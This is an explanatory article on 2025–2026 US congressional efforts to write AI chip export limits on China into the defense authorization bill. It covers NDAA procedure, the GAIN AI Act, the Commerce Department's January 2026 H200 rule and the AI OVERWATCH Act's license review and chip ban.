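# Efforts to add AI chip export restrictions to the 2026 US defense policy bill

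## The annual defense bill and US rules on chip exports

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US military policy. In 2026, members of Congress tried to use it to limit sales to China of artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department normally regulates these exports, and it can tighten or loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

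### What the NDAA does

The NDAA authorizes spending by the Department of Defense and by the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs, but it does not provide the money. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process explains that the act gives agencies no budget authority, which is the legal power to commit funds. That authority comes from a separate appropriations bill. Congress uses the NDAA to start and end military programs, set troop numbers and pay, order reports and tell officials how to use the money they get. The fiscal 2025 act was 794 pages long.

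The bill that Congress worked on during 2026 is the fiscal 2027 NDAA, because a fiscal year is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 runs from October 1, 2026 through September 30, 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Senate version, S. 4784, and the House version, H.R. 8800, each support roughly $1.15 trillion in defense spending.

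People in Washington call the NDAA "must-pass" legislation, partly because Congress has enacted a defense authorization for every fiscal year for more than six decades. The Senate Armed Services Committee counts the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th. Many of the powers in each act also expire after a year and would lapse without a new one. Section 611 of S. 4784, for instance, would extend bonuses and special pay for service members by one year. No law requires Congress to pass the NDAA, however, and the armed forces could keep drawing appropriated money without it.

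The deadline is flexible. Since fiscal 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, or around mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The same document lists six fiscal years in which a defense authorization became law despite a presidential veto. Congress overrode the veto in one of them, fiscal 2021, and passed a revised bill in the other five.

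### From committee to signature

The process starts with the president's budget request, which in 2026 reached Congress on April 3. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each hold hearings on the request and draft a bill. Each committee then holds a "markup", a meeting where members debate the draft and vote on amendments. The House committee holds its markup in public, in sessions that normally last twelve to twenty hours, according to its former chairman Thornberry (2021). The Senate committee meets mostly in private. In June 2026 the House committee approved its bill 44 to 12, and the Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9.

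Each bill next goes to the floor of its chamber. In the House, the Rules Committee writes a resolution that sets the terms of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. The House must adopt this resolution by a simple majority before it takes up the bill. Members rejected the first resolution for H.R. 8800 on June 30, 2026. They adopted a second, which listed 320 amendments, on July 21 and passed the bill the next day by 216 votes to 212. The vote was mostly along party lines, with seven Republicans against and six Democrats in favor, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House committee, told colleagues who disliked parts of the bill that the vote was "just a single step in a long process."

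Moving a bill through the Senate is harder. Leaders usually arrange debate by unanimous consent, so a single senator can cause delays by objecting. Leaders can overcome an objection through cloture, a vote to limit debate that requires three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators. They may need cloture to take up a bill, again to reach a vote on an amendment, and again to reach the final vote. Neither party held 60 seats in 2026, so the minority could keep the defense bill off the floor. It did so in July, when a cloture vote on taking up S. 4784 failed 50 to 46.

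Even when cloture succeeds, the Senate lacks time to debate most of the amendments senators file individually. The senator in charge of the bill therefore combines changes that both sides accept into one large package, the manager's amendment, which can include the full text of other bills. The package for S. 4784 was to include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Rocco's post *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for an advocacy group that supports them.

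The two chambers must then agree on a single text. The traditional method is a conference committee, a temporary panel drawn mainly from the two chambers' armed services committees. In several recent years, the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of each armed services committee have done most of the negotiating. Congressional reporters call these four the Big Four. In 2026 they were Rogers and the Democrat Adam Smith in the House, and the Republican Roger Wicker and the Democrat Jack Reed in the Senate.

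These four can write a final bill even if the Senate has never voted on its own. They did so for fiscal 2022, after disputes over amendments stalled the Senate version, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Reach Deal On Final Version Of NDAA*. They did so again for fiscal 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC and HASC Release Text of FY25 NDAA Agreement* describes a text built from the bill the House had passed and the bill the Senate committee had approved, and adds that the negotiators also considered proposals that members of both parties had filed in either chamber. An amendment that a senator has filed but no one has voted on can therefore still end up in the law if the four leaders accept it.

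The talks are private and move quickly at the end. For the fiscal 2026 bill, the four negotiators first met on November 18, 2025, and Rogers hoped to file a finished text the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). In September 2026, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) noted that the Senate might again enter negotiations with only its committee's bill.

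Both chambers then vote on the agreed text. Members cannot amend a conference report on the floor, so anyone who objects to one provision must either accept it or vote against the whole defense bill. The president, too, can sign or veto the bill only as a whole. The explanatory statement that accompanies a conference report has a section titled "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", which records what the negotiators left out.

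### Riders and committee consent

Few bills in Congress are as likely to pass as the NDAA. A companion *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service gives its regular passage as one reason members so often use it to carry legislation that belongs to other committees. A measure attached to a bill on another subject is called a rider. A standalone bill needs floor time in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign it. A rider needs the agreement of a small group of negotiators, and after that it becomes law if the defense bill does.

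Only some riders relate to the military. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2026 bill included the ROAD to Housing Act, a measure to make housing more affordable (Senate Banking Committee, *Scott Secures Key Victories in Senate-Passed NDAA*, 2025). The final act for that year included three national security measures from the Senate Banking Committee, among them the FIGHT China Act on investment in Chinese technology (Senate Banking Committee, *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence*, 2025). In July 2026 House leaders arranged for the text of H.R. 8800 to go to the Senate with a bill on voter eligibility attached.

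The armed services committees have limited power over subjects that belong to other committees. Each subject in Congress has a committee of jurisdiction, which is responsible for legislation on it. For export controls, these are the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which Republican Tim Scott of South Carolina chaired in 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under Republican Brian Mast of Florida. In June 2026, the Senate committee heard Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, argue that export controls were important to keeping the US lead over China in AI.

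In the House, committee chairs give this consent by letter. A committee with jurisdiction over part of a bill can ask to have the bill sent to it as well, which could hold up the NDAA for weeks. To avoid that, the House Armed Services Committee typically tells members who want to offer an amendment on another committee's subject to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving that right. The Congressional Research Service notes that the requirement also covers text in Armed Services' own draft. Chairs also use these exchanges to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In letters from June 2022 in the Congressional Record (2022), House Foreign Affairs pointed out that parts of that year's defense bill fell within its jurisdiction, and the Armed Services chair assured the Financial Services Committee that it would give up none of its jurisdiction by letting the bill go ahead.

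In the Senate and in the final negotiations, consent is more a matter of custom. The Big Four ask the chairs of the other committees to clear a rider before including it, because a chair who feels bypassed can object on the Senate floor, where objections can cause long delays, and can bring allies to vote against a bill that the four leaders badly want to pass. The Constitution allows the Big Four to include a provision over a chair's protest, but they seldom gain much by doing so. A refusal by either Scott or Mast could therefore be enough to keep out a rider on chip exports.

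### How the Commerce Department controls chips

The government can restrict chip exports without a new law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from statutes, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act, in which Congress delegated part of its power to regulate foreign trade, as former State Department lawyer Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

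BIS defines the chips it wants to control by setting thresholds on technical measures. These include total processing performance, which is roughly how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, performance density, which relates that figure to the size of the chip, and memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. A company that wants to send a chip above the thresholds to a restricted destination must apply for an export license, the government's permission for the sale. BIS also decides in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will almost always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each sale on its facts.

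BIS can change any of this by issuing a new regulation, and it often has. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Biden administration cut China off from processors such as Nvidia's A100, and the Commerce Department widened them a year later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia, the American company that designs the most sought-after AI chips, responded with the H20, which it made for China to perform just under the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China, but it had reversed that decision by July. Congress did not vote on either decision or on the January 2026 rule that moved the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

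The H200 and Blackwell come up throughout the debate over the defense bill. Both are graphics processing units, which carry out many calculations at once. AI developers use them for training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers its users. Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia chips, which *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) places one generation ahead of the H200. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and the top Blackwell chips are more powerful than the H200. A threshold set between the H200 and Blackwell would let China buy the older chip but not the newer one.

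### What a statute adds

A president can have the Commerce Department replace a BIS regulation, but not an act of Congress. If a law requires BIS to deny licenses for a certain class of chip, that requirement binds the current president and later ones until Congress passes another law. This is the main reason members who favored strict controls wanted them in a statute, even when existing regulations were already much the same.

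Congress has used the annual defense bill to tighten export controls before. In the late 1990s, members worried that American technology was reaching China through commercial satellite exports, which the Commerce Department licensed. In the NDAA for fiscal 1999, they reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and moved control over them to the State Department. Khawam cites the episode as evidence that Congress can roll back a president's loosening of high-technology export controls.

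How much a statute limits the president depends on its wording. The Arms Export Control Act, another law Khawam discusses, prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism but lets the president waive the ban if he notifies Congress and finds the sale essential to national security. A chip law with a similar waiver would leave him much of the discretion he has now. A law without one could become outdated, because technology changes faster than Congress acts. Khawam warns that a ban can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have weakened, and a performance threshold that only the most advanced chips meet one year may be met by ordinary chips a few years later.

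Putting chip restrictions in the NDAA also makes them harder to veto. A president who wants to sell chips to China could veto a separate export bill with little political harm to himself, and two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. Vetoing the NDAA would also mean rejecting a military pay raise and a year's worth of defense policy. A president who opposes a rider would find it easier to persuade the negotiators to drop it before the final text comes out.

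## 2025 to January 2026: the GAIN AI Act is dropped and H200 sales are allowed

The first attempt to put AI chip restrictions in the NDAA was the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips. The Senate included it in the fiscal 2026 defense bill it passed in October 2025. White House officials lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text released on December 8. That same day, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. BIS put the decision into its regulations in January 2026.

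### How the GAIN AI Act worked

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. They filed it on September 2, 2025 as an amendment to S. 2296, the Senate's fiscal 2026 NDAA. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as printed in the Congressional Record, opens with a nonbinding statement that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting many months or longer for the newest ones, and that chips made for China and similar buyers took up factory capacity that could have served American customers.

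The binding part added steps to getting an export license. A company that wanted to sell an advanced chip to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, would first have to announce the planned sale, including the price and quantity, where American buyers could see it, and then wait at least 15 business days. American customers would have a right of first refusal: if one asked for some or all of the chips on the same terms, the company would have to favor that customer over the foreign one.

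In its license application, the company would have to certify that it had done all this, that it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the sale creating a backlog or cutting into production for American customers. It also could not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms than it offered Americans. BIS would have to deny any application without the certification but could still deny one that included it, so the measure added a requirement to the existing license review rather than replacing it.

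The amendment defined an advanced chip using measures like those BIS already used. A chip qualified if it had a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. It also qualified on bandwidth alone, for instance if it could exchange 1,400 gigabytes per second with its memory. This memory bandwidth test would have covered Nvidia's H20, which combines modest computing power with fast memory.

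On November 6, while negotiators were working on the final defense bill, Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 3150. His cosponsors included Warren, the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), kept the right of first refusal and the 15 days but met several complaints from industry:

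- It exempted chips that companies do not design or market for data centers, such as those in gaming computers.
- An American request counted toward a backlog only if the customer had documented it, for example in a purchase order, and the seller could not fill it within normal delivery times.
- An American buyer who claimed the chips had to take real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
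- The seller no longer had to publish its prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names.

The revision also benefited large American cloud companies. A firm that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could ship chips without certain licenses to data centers in countries outside the restricted list, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, limit ownership by entities based in countries of concern to 10 percent, and complete yearly audits or attestations. Amazon and Microsoft responded well to the changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

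### From the Senate floor to the final negotiations

Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that on September 4 Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, proposed a package of changes to the Senate bill that included GAIN AI's requirement to serve American buyers first. The Senate agreed to the final package by unanimous consent on October 9, then passed the whole bill 77 to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes GAIN AI as part of a set of "noncontroversial" amendments. The 77 votes are weak evidence of support for the chip provision, since senators were voting on an entire year of defense policy. The unanimous consent does show that no senator objected strongly enough to block the package.

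The provision the Senate passed kept the core of the September amendment. *“America First” for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the right of first refusal and the backlog certification in its summary.

The House had passed its defense bill a month earlier, on September 10, without the GAIN AI Act. Supporters in the House proposed a companion bill at the end of October, and a draft from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, contained the same right of first refusal. But the House never voted on the companion bill, so it was up to the negotiators whether to include the provision in the final law.

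### Was there a shortage?

Banks presented the measure as putting Americans first, and told the podcast host Steve Bannon that it would stop chip exports to adversaries while American customers had a backlog. Warren said she did not want small businesses and startups to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, had written to Senate leaders in September that Nvidia's sales to China could hurt American firms that needed the same chips. After the Senate vote, the group's MacKenzie pointed to the B30A in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Nvidia was developing this chip for China, using the Blackwell design, and it was more powerful than the H20.

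An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything", according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). In a second statement to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, and warned that it would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips. Nvidia also compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation on chip exports to most of the world that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. The think tank CSIS made the same comparison in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*.

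Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) made the most detailed case against the bill. It argued that the right of first refusal would push down the price of American chips, because a Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate seriously. It also argued that foreign chipmakers could use the public notices to undercut American sellers, and that regulators could second-guess a company's forecast even when a backlog came from trouble at an outside factory that the company could not have predicted.

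Some of these objections fit the September text better than the November one. The September text required sellers to publish the price and quantity of each planned sale. The November text, S. 3150, removed that requirement, so a rival would have learned that a chip was on offer but not the terms. Both versions would have left Chinese buyers facing uncertainty.

Brookings argued that a shortage of electricity was holding back American AI more than a shortage of chips. It quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told investors in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said that her company had lacked space or power more than processors. Jassy also said that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. These remarks are evidence about two of the world's largest chip buyers, but Warren was talking about startups and small firms,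 which have far less influence with Nvidia. Neither the bill's text nor Nvidia's statements gave figures on how long smaller customers were waiting.

The bill's effect on Nvidia would have depended on whether there was a shortage. If American customers could get all the chips they wanted, Nvidia could have certified that it had no backlog, and the bill would mainly have meant paperwork and a delay of a few weeks. If demand exceeded supply, some American order would nearly always have been waiting, and the certification requirement would have worked much like a ban on sales to China. Nvidia's claim that there was no shortage is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backlog test would have done it great harm, although the test would still have affected prices and put Nvidia at risk of penalties for a wrong forecast.

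### Who took it out

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure in September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips sold around the world and worried that the bill would conflict with recent deals on sales to China. Sacks argued on social media that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, and that tight controls could let the Chinese company Huawei win the AI race.

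Sacks failed in the Senate, and the campaign moved to the negotiations over the bill. On November 19 Axios, citing four unnamed sources, reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined his effort and that officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) gave a similar account a day later. The administration had not always done what Nvidia wanted. Axios noted that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had asked Trump to discuss AI chip sales with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and that the request had caused infighting and had not succeeded.

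Supporters of export controls were dismayed. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, called the reported lobbying one of the more baffling reversals of Trump's second term.

Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican senators in Washington on December 3, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). The meeting with Trump was probably not decisive, although TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* noted that lawmakers dropped the provision not long afterward. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported before 1 p.m. in Washington that same day that lawmakers had already kept the measure out. By then White House officials had been working against it for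 more than two months. Huang's influence probably counted for more over the preceding months, when he persuaded officials that selling to China was good for the United States.

The final decision formally belonged to the Big Four, the leaders of the armed services committees, who negotiated the agreement without a conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). It is not publicly known which of them refused the provision, or whether House leaders such as Scalise told them to. Axios named the people applying pressure but not the person who gave the order, and Bloomberg Law attributed the omission to "US lawmakers". The most likely explanation is that the negotiators gave way to a White House objection that House Republican leaders passed on or supported. Wicker is a less likely source of the refusal because he had put the measure in his own package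 in September.

The negotiators kept another China measure, the FIGHT China Act. The House passed the agreement 312 to 112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 a week later, and Trump signed it on December 18.

### The H200 decision and the January rule

Trump's December 8 announcement covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. In exchange, the US government was to receive 25 percent, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the policy in a BIS press release by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

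The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision with a final rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, without a public comment period. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applies to chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls under both limits, while Nvidia's top Blackwell chips exceed them both. For eligible chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

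To get case-by-case review, an exporter must submit certifications, several of which concern supply. Sales to China must not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. The exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. For example, if Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip built only for the Chinese market would have an allowance of zero because it would have no US sales.

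The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence purposes, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any remote users in China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on AI models trained on the chips to users not named in the application unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated.

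BIS and the other agencies that review applications can still refuse an exporter that meets every condition. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but Chinese demand was uncertain. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported for Bloomberg that Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

The rule doesn't require any payment to the government. The government had to collect its 25 percent another way, in part because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At about the same time, the administration raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, but the rule covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so a chip bound for China has to enter the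 country first. The government can then collect its share as a tariff.

### How much of GAIN AI is in the H200 rule

In July 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) described the rule as a partial victory, stating that the administration had incorporated the "core principles" of GAIN AI into it. The table compares the rule with Banks's November 2025 bill.

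| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American buyers' right to buy first | Public notice, at least 15 business days to respond, preference over the foreign buyer | None |
| Unfilled American orders | No current backlog, and none reasonably foreseeable for 12 months | No delay to existing or new orders |
| Production capacity | No foreseeable cut in critical capacity for American buyers | No diversion of factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
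| Prices | No better terms for foreign buyers | No condition |
| Limit on quantity | None | Half of US shipments of the same product |
| Application without the certification | BIS must deny it | Presumption of denial |

Banks is right that the rule, like his bill, is meant to keep sales to China from leaving American customers short. The rule is stricter in one respect, because it protects American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, while GAIN AI covered only orders for the chip being exported and similar products. Under the rule, a sale of H200s must not delay an American order for Blackwells. The bill has no equivalent to the rule's cap on quantity or to most of its security conditions.

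The rule, however, lacks GAIN AI's central mechanism, the right of first refusal. American startups would have learned of planned sales under the bill and could have claimed the chips, but they get no notice under the rule. BIS relies on data from the exporter, which it can check however it thinks appropriate, and it can rewrite or drop the conditions whenever the administration chooses.

The two measures also reflected different views on what China should be able to buy. The amendment that Banks and Warren filed in September 2025 included a nonbinding declaration that US policy should be to deny licenses for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The H200 scores about 15,800. Banks left the declaration out of S. 3150. If GAIN AI had become law, Trump could still have approved H200 sales to China, but Nvidia would have had to offer the chips to American buyers first.

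## December 2025 to June 2026: the AI OVERWATCH Act and a congressional check on licenses

On December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, to let Congress review such sales in advance. The Commerce Department would have to show two congressional committees every license it planned to grant for an advanced AI chip bound for China, then wait 30 days before issuing it. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. By then the bill also banned sales to China of the most capable chips, including Nvidia's top Blackwell models.

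The GAIN AI Act had dealt mainly with who could buy a chip first, while the new bill addressed whether China should get the chip at all. Mast was well placed to promote it because, as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he could schedule a committee vote on his own bill and would not have to persuade another chairman to let it into the House defense bill.

### Which chips and which buyers

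U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Mast introduced it, covers the advanced computing chips that BIS already controls, close equivalents, and any other data center chip that meets any of several thresholds. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, and the H200's is more than three times that. Weaker chips qualify if they are dense enough or have fast enough memory, with the same thresholds as in the GAIN AI Act. A chip also qualifies if it can exchange at least 1,100 gigabytes per second with other chips, or 1,700 with its memory and other chips combined.

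The ban was added later, in the version that Mast's committee approved in January 2026, and Banks and Warren kept it in S. 4456 (U.S. Congress, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). It would require BIS to deny every license to sell a "restricted" chip to a country of concern. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance is at least 21,000, the same threshold that BIS used in its January rule on the H200. It is also restricted if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The density test would cover small chips made with the same technology as the best large ones. Without it, a buyer could get around the limit by installing more of the small chips.

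The ban also covers any chip that first goes on the market after January 1, 2026, if it meets the bill's ordinary processing or density thresholds. This clause is meant to prevent another chip like the H20, which was built to fall just under the limits. BIS could still license the H200, which was already on sale before 2026, but not a new chip with the same power. Khawam concludes that companies could no longer design chips around the rules, but the clause has no bandwidth test. A new chip with modest computing power and very fast memory, like the H20, would therefore need a license but escape the ban.

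The ban has no waiver and no end date, unlike the 18-month ban that came out of the later negotiations. BIS could change the thresholds no sooner than 24 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. It would also need a finding that the change would not harm national security, 30 days of consultation with Congress, and a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a panel of the agencies that review export licenses. If the strategy arrived after January 20, 2027, the thresholds would stay fixed past the end of Trump's term.

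The countries of concern in every version are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Mast's original bill added Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Later versions instead let the secretary of state add other countries under a US arms embargo. A buyer counts as Chinese if it is located in China or if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, would therefore need the same license as Alibaba. BIS could not issue general licenses, which let companies export without applying for each sale.

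### What the Commerce Department would have to certify

At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, the under secretary who runs BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The file would name the buyer and give the quantity, the technical specifications and any conditions on the license. Under S. 4456 the under secretary would also have to certify four things:

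- Enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not helped, and will not help, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly.
- The sale will not hurt the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and parts to American buyers.
- It will not hurt American technology leadership, or the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
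- It will not hurt US national security.

He would have to attach the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale would affect American AI leadership. The Director of National Intelligence could add a competing assessment.

Read literally, these conditions would rule out most sales to China. The safeguards certification in S. 4456 includes a statement that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer supports such capabilities. Khawam notes that the Defense Department already identifies Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, as a "Chinese Military Company". The condition on computing power would be just as hard to meet, since every H200 in a Chinese data center adds to China's total. But the under secretary works for the president, and the bill gives nobody else the power to overrule his certification. An administration that wanted to sell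 could read the conditions loosely, and Congress itself would then have to stop the sale.

### How Congress could block a license

Under Mast's bill, BIS could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. As with an ordinary bill, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, and the president can veto it. The president probably would veto it, since his own administration had approved the sale, and Congress would then have to override him. If Congress did nothing, BIS could issue the license. The Tom's Hardware headline *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* therefore exaggerates the bill's effect.

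The original bill made it easier to hold a vote. In the Senate, it applied the debate limits from the 1976 law on arms exports, so a simple majority could bring a resolution to a final vote without cloture. In the House, a resolution would get priority over other business only after the Foreign Affairs Committee had reported it, so the committee could still block it by not reporting it.

In June 2026 Mast submitted a new version as an amendment to the House defense bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the joint resolution but drops the fast-track procedure, so 41 senators could block a vote. It also bars a resolution from including any licensing information beyond the buyer, the quantity and the chips' technical details, presumably to protect business secrets.

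S. 4456 has no clause on joint resolutions. Congress could still pass a law against a particular sale, but the 30 days would serve only as a warning period. Both the Senate bill and the June text double the wait to 60 days for files that arrive between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer recess.

### The comparison with arms sales

The sponsors modeled the review on the Arms Export Control Act. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) that the bill would let Congress oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". Since the mid-1970s, presidents have had to notify Congress before approving major weapons sales, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block a sale by joint resolution in that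 time. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has stopped a sale.

Congress has had more influence through a process that no statute requires. The State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Staff members ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. If the chair or the senior minority member of a committee places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally does not send the formal notice until it has settled the matter with that member. Presidents have tolerated this because it spares them public fights over sales to friendly governments. They can still ignore a hold, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 when it formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

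The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal notice but leaves the informal process to develop on its own. Khawam doubts it would, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with its purpose. Without holds, the committees would have 30 days to judge a complicated sale they might be hearing about for the first time. Given the record on arms sales, the review would probably have stopped few H200 shipments directly. It could still have deterred some, since officials would have had to put their reasons in writing and defend them to committees that disliked the policy.

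A president can skip the review of an arms sale by certifying that an emergency requires it, but the chip bill has no such exception. Khawam finds the omission defensible because arms sales go mostly to friendly countries, while the chip bill covers only exports to adversaries. He can think of no plausible emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### Existing licenses and trusted companies

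All versions would cancel existing licenses for covered chips to countries of concern on the day the bill became law, including any that BIS had granted under its January rule. BIS would then have to refuse every new application until 14 days after the administration delivered its strategy. S. 4456 calls this document the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and gives BIS one business day to refuse each application that arrives during this period. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely decide how long the freeze lasted and could deliver the strategy quickly if it wanted H200 sales to resume soon.

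The bill would loosen controls for some American companies operating abroad. It adopts the exemption for "trusted United States persons" from the November 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act. Khawam gives Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely examples. The exemption applies to Blackwells as well as H200s, so Amazon, for example, could equip its own data center in the United Arab Emirates with Nvidia's best chips without applying for a license. To qualify, a company would have to meet limits on ownership and location like those in GAIN AI, and standards for physical and online security.

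Mast's original exemption would have covered any destination that was not a country of concern, including places under a US arms embargo, such as Belarus. The later texts exclude those places. They also require trusted companies to check who their customers are and direct the Commerce Department to consider extending the program to certain allied countries.

By June 2026 the House and Senate texts were nearly identical, apart from the joint resolution and a yearly Defense Department report.

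| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most capable chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint resolution to block a license | Yes, with fast-track procedure | No | Yes, without fast-track procedure |
| Wait after notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, 60 in summer | 30 days, 60 in summer |
| Certification that the government has no information linking the buyer to military or intelligence work | No | Yes | Yes |
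| Earliest change to the thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |
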